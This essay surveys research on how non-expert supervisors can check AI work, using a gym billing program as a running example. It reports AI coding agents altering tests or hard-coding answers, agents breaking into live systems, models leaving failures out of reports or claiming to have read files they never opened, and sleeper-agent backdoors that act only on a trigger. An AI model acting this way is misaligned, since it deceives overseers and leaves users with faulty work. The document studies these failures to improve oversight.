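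### Quality, approval and reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

- True quality is what people actually want, such as a program that bills every member correctly.
- Human approval is what a person decides after inspecting the work, usually in limited time.
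- The training reward is an automatic score that imitates human approval, because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

Training increases the reward, but it improves true quality only to the extent that the reward reflects quality. A reward modeled on people's judgments will also reproduce their oversights.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 billing programs, of which 600 are sound, 300 fail visibly and 100 have a silent defect. The manager rejects the visible failures and approves the rest, giving a top rating to 20% of the sound programs and 40% of those with a silent defect. (A program that ignores refunds has a shorter, clearer summary because there is less to explain.) The developer then trains the AI to write only programs that the manager would approve, or only those that would get a top rating. For simplicity, suppose the reward matches the manager's judgments perfectly.

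| | Before training | Trained on approved programs | Trained on top-rated programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 86% | 75% |
| Visible failure | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Silent defect | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| Share the manager approves | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Manager's miss rate | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Training on approval helps a good deal here, raising the share of sound programs from 60% to 86%. But the manager can't see any of the flaws that remain, so their miss rate rises from 25% to 100% even though they are as skilled as before. Their approval also becomes uninformative, because every program now passes. Before training, a program they approved was more likely to be sound than one picked at random.

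Selecting for top ratings produces worse programs. A quarter now have a silent defect, and fewer are sound than under the milder selection. The manager, who sees no failures and likes the programs more than ever, would probably think the AI had improved.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training spreads a flaw in this way. They study sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong, but the result holds for any unwanted behaviour. The usual training objective favours outputs with a high reward while keeping the AI close to the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies each output's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

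Let *p* be the original share of outputs with the flaw, *m*₁ the average weight of those outputs, and *m*₀ the average weight of all the others. After training, the flawed share is *p* · *m*₁ / (*p* · *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *m*₀). Subtracting the original share *p* gives:

change in flawed share = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*p* · *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *m*₀)

So the flaw becomes more common exactly when the flawed outputs have the higher average weight. Selecting top-rated programs weights each program by its chance of a top rating. That chance is 0.4 for programs with a silent defect and 0.133 (120 out of 900) for the others. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.267 / 0.16 = 0.15, so the share of programs with a silent defect rises from 10% to 25%.

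If the original model never produces the flaw, *p* is zero and training does not introduce it. But a rare flaw can become common if its weight is large enough. The result of strong training depends heavily on the few outputs with the highest rewards, so a flaw that lowers the reward on average can still spread if a few flawed outputs score extremely well.

### A backflip and a grasp

The idea of training on approval owes much to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, gave them one or two sentences about each task, and showed them pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds. The contractors picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. These choices trained a reward model, which in turn trained the AI. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons taught the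 AI almost as well as the tasks' own scoring rules did. (One of the researchers stood in for the contractors on two of the tasks.)

In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result isn't direct evidence about non-experts, but judging a backflip probably took no special knowledge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls the task "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Writing a scoring rule by hand took the researchers two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

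The same post describes the robot hand that hovered in front of an object instead of grasping it. A video is enough to judge a backflip, because a robot that appears to turn over in the air and land upright has done one. But a grasp depends on the distance between the hand and the object, which a flat picture from one angle doesn't show. If a real grasp and a near miss look the same, they get the same approval, and training doesn't favor the real one.

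The evaluators needed a better depth cue rather than more expertise, since everyone knows what a grasp is. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This worked because the researchers could tell what was missing. The gym manager is worse off, because they don't know which part of the program they are overlooking.

Evaluators can't observe some aspects of quality. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques (turning forces), but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching the robot can't see torques. That was sensible in a simulation, but a real robot trained on people's judgments of video clips might wear out its joints even if every clip looked fine.

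Training only on old judgements can also teach an AI the wrong behaviour. In one test with the video game Pong, a reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, with the game's real score standing in for a human judge. The AI sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly. Fresh comparisons can correct this kind of mistake, provided that the judge can see what is wrong.

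### Higher approval without better work

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on approval makes an AI's errors harder to catch. They used two tasks.

In the reading task, the AI chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know whether the output came from the AI before or after training.

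For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models in training. A task-specific one imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AIs.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they used a simple rule instead. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded the AI whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63). The verdicts were less strongly correlated with whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

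The programming reward closely resembles supervision by outcomes. A manager applies much the same rule by approving a new billing program after trying it on two ordinary members and seeing the right totals.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
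| Miss rate before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The AI's work was hardly more correct after training. The miss rates cover only questions that the AI got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. After the AI was trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than chance.

Evaluators in the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained AI's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so their mistakes didn't come from a lack of effort. But the trained AI's faulty programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas the untrained AI's usually failed the first one. In one pair, the trained AI's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained AI's passed 58%, yet the evaluator caught only the error in the untrained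 AI's program.

The trained AI's faulty programs were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators towards relying on tests. Nobody read any code during training, so the AI can't have earned a higher reward by confusing a reader. Perhaps the code became less readable because nothing in the reward encouraged readable code. If so, a supervisor can lose a useful cue even when removing it doesn't increase the AI's reward.

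As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness. The models' answers became more accurate, and the miss rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than training itself, caused most of the harm.

The study is good evidence that training on approval can raise the miss rate, but not of how much it does so in current products. The models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which was small even in 2024. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such problems, and their remaining mistakes could be easier or harder to find. The evaluators had only minutes and might have caught more with a whole afternoon, although many real approvals take less than ten minutes. The study didn't compare people of different ability, and none of the ten programming evaluators was a novice. With so few of them, the increase in their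 error rates was barely statistically significant.

### An update that users liked

Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

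OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Before the release, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and the company had no specific test for it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' unease is an example of what Klein calls problem detection.

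Outcome feedback worked well here and exposed the problem quickly. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began to withdraw it on Monday. But ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, and the company could look for patterns across all of them. A single user who had received one pleasant answer would have had little evidence of a problem. Flattery, unlike a missing subtraction, is also easy to recognise once somebody has pointed it out.

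The episode can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because several things changed at once and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

### Coding agents that pass the tests

Agents in 2026 write far more code than Wen's models could, and people often judge that code by automatic tests. To measure how much such tests can miss, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-reading program to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that covered each feature separately, while hidden tests combined those features as real users would. For the billing program, one visible test might enter a refund and another a cancellation, and a hidden test would enter both for the same member.

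Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. On tasks the researchers solved in fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. On tasks that took them more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Letting the agents keep revising their programs didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

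Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is probably too broad. Some cases clearly were reward hacking, such as a "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that builds each feature properly and then fails to make them work together may just have made a mistake, and ordinary incompetence could also explain why weaker models have larger gaps. Whatever its cause, the gap is a good measure of how far visible results can overstate the quality of the work.

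Clear cases of gaming seem to depend heavily on the quality of the checks. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight recent models on nine programming problems with faulty tests, which rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. In 23.6% of 360 runs, the agent hard-coded an expected answer or altered the tests. Agents almost never did this when the tests were correct. With faulty tests, a written policy and a way to report the fault cut the rate to 5.3%. The 23.6% figure overestimates the rate for models in general, because Gomez left out six models that had rarely or never gamed the tests in an initial screening.

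This is a problem for novices, whose checks are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the manager gives the agent an example bill but forgets to subtract a refund from the total. A correct program will fail that check. The agent could report the mistake, or it could make the program return the manager's wrong total for that one member. If it does the latter, the manager will see the test pass and become more confident in the wrong total.

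Gomez also describes a much more serious case, in which agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations faced tasks that were impossible as set up. The agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the fault, and ended up breaking into the live systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Reports that leave things out

When the work is too long or too technical to inspect, a novice may rely on the AI's own report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training AI. The benchmark was a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

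GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement, but both write-ups implied success. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance.

Suppose an AI tests a method that does nothing, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If the AI does ten runs and reports only the best, that score will be about 1.5 points above the average, and a reader who sees only that score will think the method works. Reporting the best run is a form of selection, much like choosing the top-rated programs, except that the AI makes the choice.

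The models' records show that both recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye say the write-ups left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, but weren't directly untrue. A novice who checked every sentence might therefore have found nothing false. Epoch's researchers found the problem by examining the experiments, and leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently.

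Other agents have made claims that a user could disprove with a simple record of the files they opened. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In runs with such claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

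Neither study shows where this behaviour came from. Training on approval is a plausible cause, because a person who can't tell a complete review from an incomplete one will tend to prefer the report that sounds complete. But the models' training included much more than that, and nobody has yet separated the possible causes.

### How error, gaming and deception look to a supervisor

A billing program can go wrong in three ways that look quite different when the manager inspects it.

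| | What the AI did | What the manager sees at inspection | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Overlooked refunds | An ordinary program and an accurate but incomplete summary | Members with refunds get wrong bills |
| Specification gaming | Wrote a program that gives the right totals only for the manager's three test members | Three passed tests | Nearly everyone else gets a wrong bill |
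| Deception | Overlooked refunds but reported that it had tested them | A false reason not to check refunds | Members with refunds get wrong bills |

The honest error and the deception lead to the same complaints, so the manager can't use outcome feedback to tell them apart, but should respond to them differently. If the error was honest, the manager can ask the AI what it tested and will probably learn that it never tried a refund. An AI that was being deceptive may answer the same question with another false assurance, and the manager may then look for the cause at the front desk instead.

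Specification gaming makes the stated measure of success unreliable, but other cues can still work. For example, testing a fourth member would immediately expose the program in the table, but rerunning the three original tests would not. Crude gaming like this is also fairly easy to catch from results, because almost every bill is wrong. The subtler gaps that Zhao and colleagues found are harder to notice, because the program works until someone uses two features together.

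Deception can make a cue worse than useless. Suppose "I tested refunds" used to appear mostly in the summaries of sound programs, so the manager learned to trust it. If training rewards the sentence whether or not it is true, the AI will write it in every summary, and its cue validity will fall to zero. If the AI writes it mainly when the refund code is weak, the sentence will indicate a problem, but the manager, going by experience, will take it as reassurance.

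The categories overlap. The robot hand won approval, its stated measure, by creating a false impression, so it was both gaming and deceiving. In Epoch's test, repeating the runs gamed the score, and leaving them out of the report misled the reader. Training on approval can also unintentionally turn one kind of failure into another. If an AI makes honest mistakes and sometimes describes them too favourably, those descriptions will earn more approval, and the AI will learn to produce more of them.

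### Good behaviour while someone is watching

Suppose the manager inspects 50 programs closely and all of them are sound. An AI that fails 10% of the time, whether or not anyone is checking, would have a 0.5% chance of producing 50 sound programs in a row, so this result is strong evidence that the manager's AI is not such an AI.

A manager can't use a clean record of inspected work to tell an AI that always does good work from one that does good work only when checked, because both produce the same record. If the manager initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI does good work only when checked and a 99% chance that it always does, the odds stay at 1 to 99 after 50 sound programs, or after 5,000. The 3/*n* rule doesn't help, because it applies only when the inspected cases are a fair sample of all cases.

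A clean record is informative if an AI that behaves well only when watched sometimes fails to recognise that someone is watching. If it made that mistake in 1% of inspected cases, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without being caught. A clean record over those 300 cases would therefore divide the odds that the manager has such an AI by about 20. But the manager doesn't know how often such an AI would make the mistake, and a more capable one would presumably make it less often.

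In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained such an AI, a "sleeper agent" that wrote flawed code only when a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. Tests without the trigger would have shown nothing wrong. The researchers built this behaviour in on purpose, so their result shows that it is possible but isn't evidence that it is common.

Other ways of detecting this behaviour are also hard to rely on. Researchers could detect the sleeper agent's flawed programs almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. But when Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on the model they had trained on simple tests, it did little better than guessing. So a method that works on deliberately planted behaviour may fail on behaviour that emerged from ordinary training.

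An AI can behave differently in checked and unchecked cases without knowing that anyone is watching. If the manager only checks bills for ordinary months, approval can teach the AI to get those months right, but it can't correct what the AI does in a month with refunds. As with the sleeper agent, the manager sees good results in the checked cases but learns little about the rest.

Outcomes have one advantage over inspection here, since a member can complain about a wrong bill whether or not the manager inspected the program. If the programs the manager approves without inspection fail more often than the inspected ones, that is a warning. But it comes only after the harm, and only if the failures are visible.

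## Methods that let non-experts check more

The gym manager can check some of the AI's work without learning to read Python. Someone can tell them which signs to look for or give them a second opinion. They can also break the work into questions they can answer, or have a machine do part of the checking. Most of these methods still need an expert, some for every piece of work and others only once.

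### Cues from experts

A checklist is probably the easiest way to give non-experts an expert's cues. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the hardest step was thinking of the right thing to test. Participants who did so recognised the defect 75% of the time, compared with 45% overall. If a checklist had prompted everyone to run such a test, the overall rate might have approached 75%, though this estimate is optimistic because people who think of a good test are probably also better at understanding its result.

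A programmer could write a checklist for billing programs in an afternoon. Its steps might be to enter a charge and an equal refund, then cancel a charge, then do both for the same member. The manager could use it on every later program without reading any code. But a checklist covers only the faults its author thought of. And if a developer trains an AI on the approval of people who all use the same checklist, the AI may learn to pass those checks even when its programs have other faults.

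Experts can't always write such a list from memory. The neonatal nurses who detected infections early could name their cues only after researchers interviewed them about specific cases. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues adapted that kind of interview to AI and then had an automated grader apply the results in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). They work with Forum AI, a company that builds such graders.

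They first asked senior experts to judge real AI answers and explain which signs they used and what would have changed their minds. They wrote a set of standards from these interviews, then asked other experts to apply the standards separately to see whether those experts agreed with each other. Finally, they adjusted an AI grader until its labels matched the experts' and tested it on answers it hadn't seen.

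The standards were first applied to AI answers about the news. They classify each source an answer cites as one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and record whether a state controls the outlet. The grader's agreement with experts about which sources were bad was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two AI agents that had to invent their own standards from a short description scored 0.03 and 0.30.

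The comparison is a little unfair to the two agents, because they had no expert-labelled examples and nobody had told them what the experts counted as a bad source. But it does show that a capable AI won't necessarily guess what experts care about. The grader was also much weaker at judging the sourcing of a whole answer, where its scores had only a 0.37 correlation with the experts'.

Goldfarb and colleagues haven't yet reported results for factual accuracy, which is where a novice would most like help. Each new field needs its own experts, standards and labelled examples, so a grader for news can't be used for ceilings. Once a grader exists, a novice can use it as often as they like, but they still need an expert to find out when it is wrong.

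How a tool displays work can also make cues easier to find. In a short, timed experiment, *ExCritique* (2026) found that people identified a larger number of problematic AI-written explanations with an interactive visual tool than with a simpler one. The tool is meant for researchers and practitioners, so complete novices might benefit less.

### Two AIs that argue

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Suppose a manager has to judge whether a ceiling plan is safe. If one AI argues that it is and the other that it isn't, the second has a reason to point out that the plan never mentions anchors. The manager then doesn't have to think of the anchors and only has to judge whether the first AI has a good reply. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to expose.

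Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct about half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. More persuasive debaters improved accuracy, while more persuasive single advisers lowered it. The debaters had an advantage, though, because they could quote from a text that the judges couldn't read.

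Two newer studies tested people's judgements before and after a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people about COVID-19, for example whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. Both teams chose participants so that about half began with mistaken or sceptical general views on the topic.

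| Questions | Aid | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61% | 60% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Science and technology | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The starting score of 41% in the third row makes that result look better than it is. A group that starts below 50% on two-choice questions can improve just by guessing again. Only about 90 people judged these debates, so a final score of 58% isn't clearly better than chance. The COVID-19 gain is smaller but rests on 448 debates.

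Carro and colleagues got the best results from a group vote, which combined people's separate answers and gave more weight to confident ones. When groups instead discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy barely changed (63% before the discussion and 62% after). If the manager has two colleagues who also know nothing about ceilings, collecting three separate votes may work better than holding a meeting.

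People's confidence was also more useful after a debate than in the coding experiment. Of the people who had read a debate, 61% were right. Just over a quarter rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of that group were right. A manager could therefore act on the confident judgements and send the rest to an expert, though one in four of the confident ones would still be wrong.

Using a cheaper AI as the judge is riskier. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

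### A fairer comparison for debate

An adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to beat, but real AI systems choose their own answers and are usually right more often. In the results from Rahman and colleagues, people with a single adviser were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same with an adviser that was right 75% of the time, people would be right in roughly 72% of cases, slightly more than the 70% they achieved after a debate.

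However, overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the AI's errors people catch. With a single adviser, people caught 37% of its wrong answers and wrongly rejected 16% of its right ones. In a debate, the judge doesn't know which side the AI would have chosen. If judges are right 70% of the time whether the AI's answer is right or wrong, they will catch 70% of its errors and wrongly reject 30% of its right answers. For an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the flawed share of approved work would fall to 4.5% with debate and 7.7% with the adviser. Debate would also reject more good work, so it might be better for a ceiling plan and worse for a visitor forecast. The questions an AI gets wrong are probably harder than average, so the 70% catch rate may be too high.

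In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this fairer comparison. They used an AI that gave its own answer and was right 75% of the time, and they told participants that it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). Participants guessed, questioned the AI for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers, much like a very short debate.

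Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the AI. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Offering a bonus had no detectable effect.

Each participant got one question that the AI had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, a catch rate of 38%, and wrongly rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers. Reading both arguments seemed to help on the questions the AI had got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

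Even the 38% overstates how well the participants did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had changed to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. This supervisory skill took no knowledge of law or medicine, but it won't work on an AI whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

The second experiment gave people more time and outside evidence. It had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions in the same four fields, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw the AI's answer and reasoning first, and half also received a list from the same AI of things to look up. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

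After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any detail they could confirm as support for the conclusion. Someone checking the ceiling plan might look up the grade of steel, find that it exists, and trust the plan more, although this has nothing to do with the anchors. The research was still of some use, since people moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong.

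Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion, but the result gives some reason to form an opinion before reading the AI's.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people who simply asked a modern AI for its own answer. The study by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because its single adviser also argued for an assigned side rather than giving its own answer. These methods also seem to be rare outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

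### Critiques and combined answers

A critique is a simpler kind of second opinion, in which one AI lists the faults in another's work. It can help because a fault is often easier to confirm than to find. But novices may not know which criticisms are valid, and neither may experts outside their own specialty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers. One scientist said they were not an expert in the analysis but wrote that "this critique seems reasonable".

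Suppose an AI critic objects to 80% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones. If 100 programs in 1,000 are flawed, it will object to 80 of them and to 180 sound ones, so fewer than a third of its objections will be right. A manager who can't tell which objections are right has to reject all 260 programs or ignore some real faults. It would be better to ask the critic for a demonstration. The manager can't easily judge "the refund code looks fragile", but can test "enter a $30 charge and a $30 refund, and the total will be $30 instead of $0" in a minute.

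Another approach is to use the AI's answer when it is likely to be right and a person's when it isn't. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with over 420 members of the public and the AI model GPT-5-mini, on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. A program chose between the two answers by comparing the person's confidence with the AI's, after adjusting each for how reliable it had been on other questions.

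The AI alone was right on 68.9% of questions, people on 49.9% (taking the majority answer), and the combination on 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect choice between them would have reached 77.8%. The combination fell well short of that because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence gave no useful information.

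Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17 points where the AI had been right but by 5 points where it had been wrong, and the 5-point gain could be due to chance. The method mostly helped people agree with right answers, which isn't much help to a supervisor trying to catch wrong ones.

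In a test of spotting an AI with a hidden agenda, people scored 83% and an AI judge scored 82%. People picked up attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI judge was better at spotting technical threats. Novices may therefore be able to help detect deception, if someone finds a good way to choose between their answer and the AI judge's.

### Smaller questions

People who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge parts of it. Xu and colleagues had the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and ask people about the parts it was unsure of. On questions about long texts, this raised accuracy by 25 points, but on graduate-level science questions it lowered it by 42. (Both figures come from only a handful of questions.)

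Splitting the check into smaller questions made no difference to detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Splitting up the work also takes some expertise, because whoever does it has to know what the whole check is for.

Zhou and colleagues' system asks the user smaller questions before the AI writes any code. It divides a request for a website into topics such as core functions and business rules. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses each answer to decide what to ask next, and finally writes a detailed document for a coding agent to follow.

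The system might ask the gym manager whether a class that ends at 10:00 clashes with one that starts at 10:00 in the same room. Eleven of the 12 people who worked on the timetable program failed to fix its handling of this case, but anyone who runs a gym could answer the question immediately.

To test the system, Zhou and colleagues took 37 descriptions of websites, based on real ones, and measured how many of the requirements appeared in the finished document:

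| AI that wrote the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, compares the last two columns for Gemini. This is the most favorable comparison because Gemini's documents were worse after ordinary conversation than with no questions. For Claude, structured questions improved on the no-questions result by only two percentage points.

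The users in these tests were also simulated, by another AI that could look up every answer in the full list of requirements. Real people may not have thought about half of the topics. Only one real non-expert tried the system, on ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding could spread through later answers, and say that the system isn't intended for safety-critical work.

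A good document specifies what the program should do, but doesn't verify that the program does it. Even after the manager has said that back-to-back classes don't clash, someone still has to check whether the program follows that rule.

### Ruling out wrong answers

Sometimes no single person knows enough to give the right answer, but several people can each rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial answers.

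Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in that specialist's field. If the specialist says no, that rules out one answer.

Let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *q* the share of these questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer. When the AI is right, it always avoids it. When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist has ruled out one of those at random. It therefore avoids the ruled-out answer with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), which gives:

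*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1)

Rearranging this gives the accuracy:

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If each question has four possible answers and the AI avoids the ruled-out answer 95% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. Evaluators can calculate this without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

The method needs more labels, because each one carries less information. To match the precision of *n* full answers, researchers need *n*(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) partial ones. With four options (*K*) and an accuracy (*A*) of 80%, that is 3.5 times as many. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues faced roughly the second situation when they asked an AI to sort Japanese financial reports by industry, and their estimates from partial answers alone varied widely.

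Results were better on medical abstracts, where partial answers gave an estimate of 69% and full answers gave 70%. But no specialists took part in either test. The researchers used the known right answers to work out what specialists would have said. Real specialists would sometimes be wrong or unsure, and their fields would overlap.

To check a single diagnosis, it would be simpler to ask a specialist in the field that the AI named. Choosing specialists at random is useful for measuring accuracy because the same answers can then score any number of AIs. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which a ceiling plan doesn't have. But ruling things out can help with the $30 overcharge, which had four possible causes. The front desk staff may be able to rule out a typing mistake, even if they don't know what went wrong in the program.

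### Checks that a machine can run

Once someone states a rule, a machine can apply it thousands of times. Knowing only what a refund is, the manager could ask for a test that makes up 10,000 bills, adds a charge and an equal refund to each, and confirms that the total doesn't change. The program that ignored refunds would fail on the first bill.

A formal proof can cover every case, including those a test doesn't try. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a precise formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and results it has already checked. Acceptance doesn't depend on whether a famous mathematician or an error-prone AI wrote the proof, or on how convincing the argument sounds.

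The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, together with a formal version for Lean. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. NP-hard roughly means at least as hard as a large family of difficult problems. The task must be NP-hard however strictly one defines "nearly all" and "hardly any", as long as the unknowns can take enough different values.

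Lean can check whether such a proof is correct, even for someone who can't follow any of it. But it can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. If the statement had covered only some definitions of "nearly all" and "hardly any" instead of every definition, the claim would have been much weaker, and Lean would still have accepted a valid proof of it. So someone who knows the field has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, including the definition of NP-hard, though this is far less work than checking the proof.

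The same thing can happen with software. Suppose the manager asks for a proof that the timetable program never produces overlapping bookings and that its bookings cover exactly the hours of the original classes. The proof would be valid even though the faulty program wrongly merges a spin class from 9:00 to 10:00 with a yoga class from 10:00 to 11:00, because the merged booking overlaps with nothing and covers the same two hours.

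The missing condition is that back-to-back classes must stay separate. The manager knows this but may not think to say it, and probably couldn't tell from the formal version that it was missing. They could ask to see a few small timetables that the conditions allow. If one showed a single booking from 9:00 to 11:00 in place of two classes, it would look odd to anyone who runs the gym.

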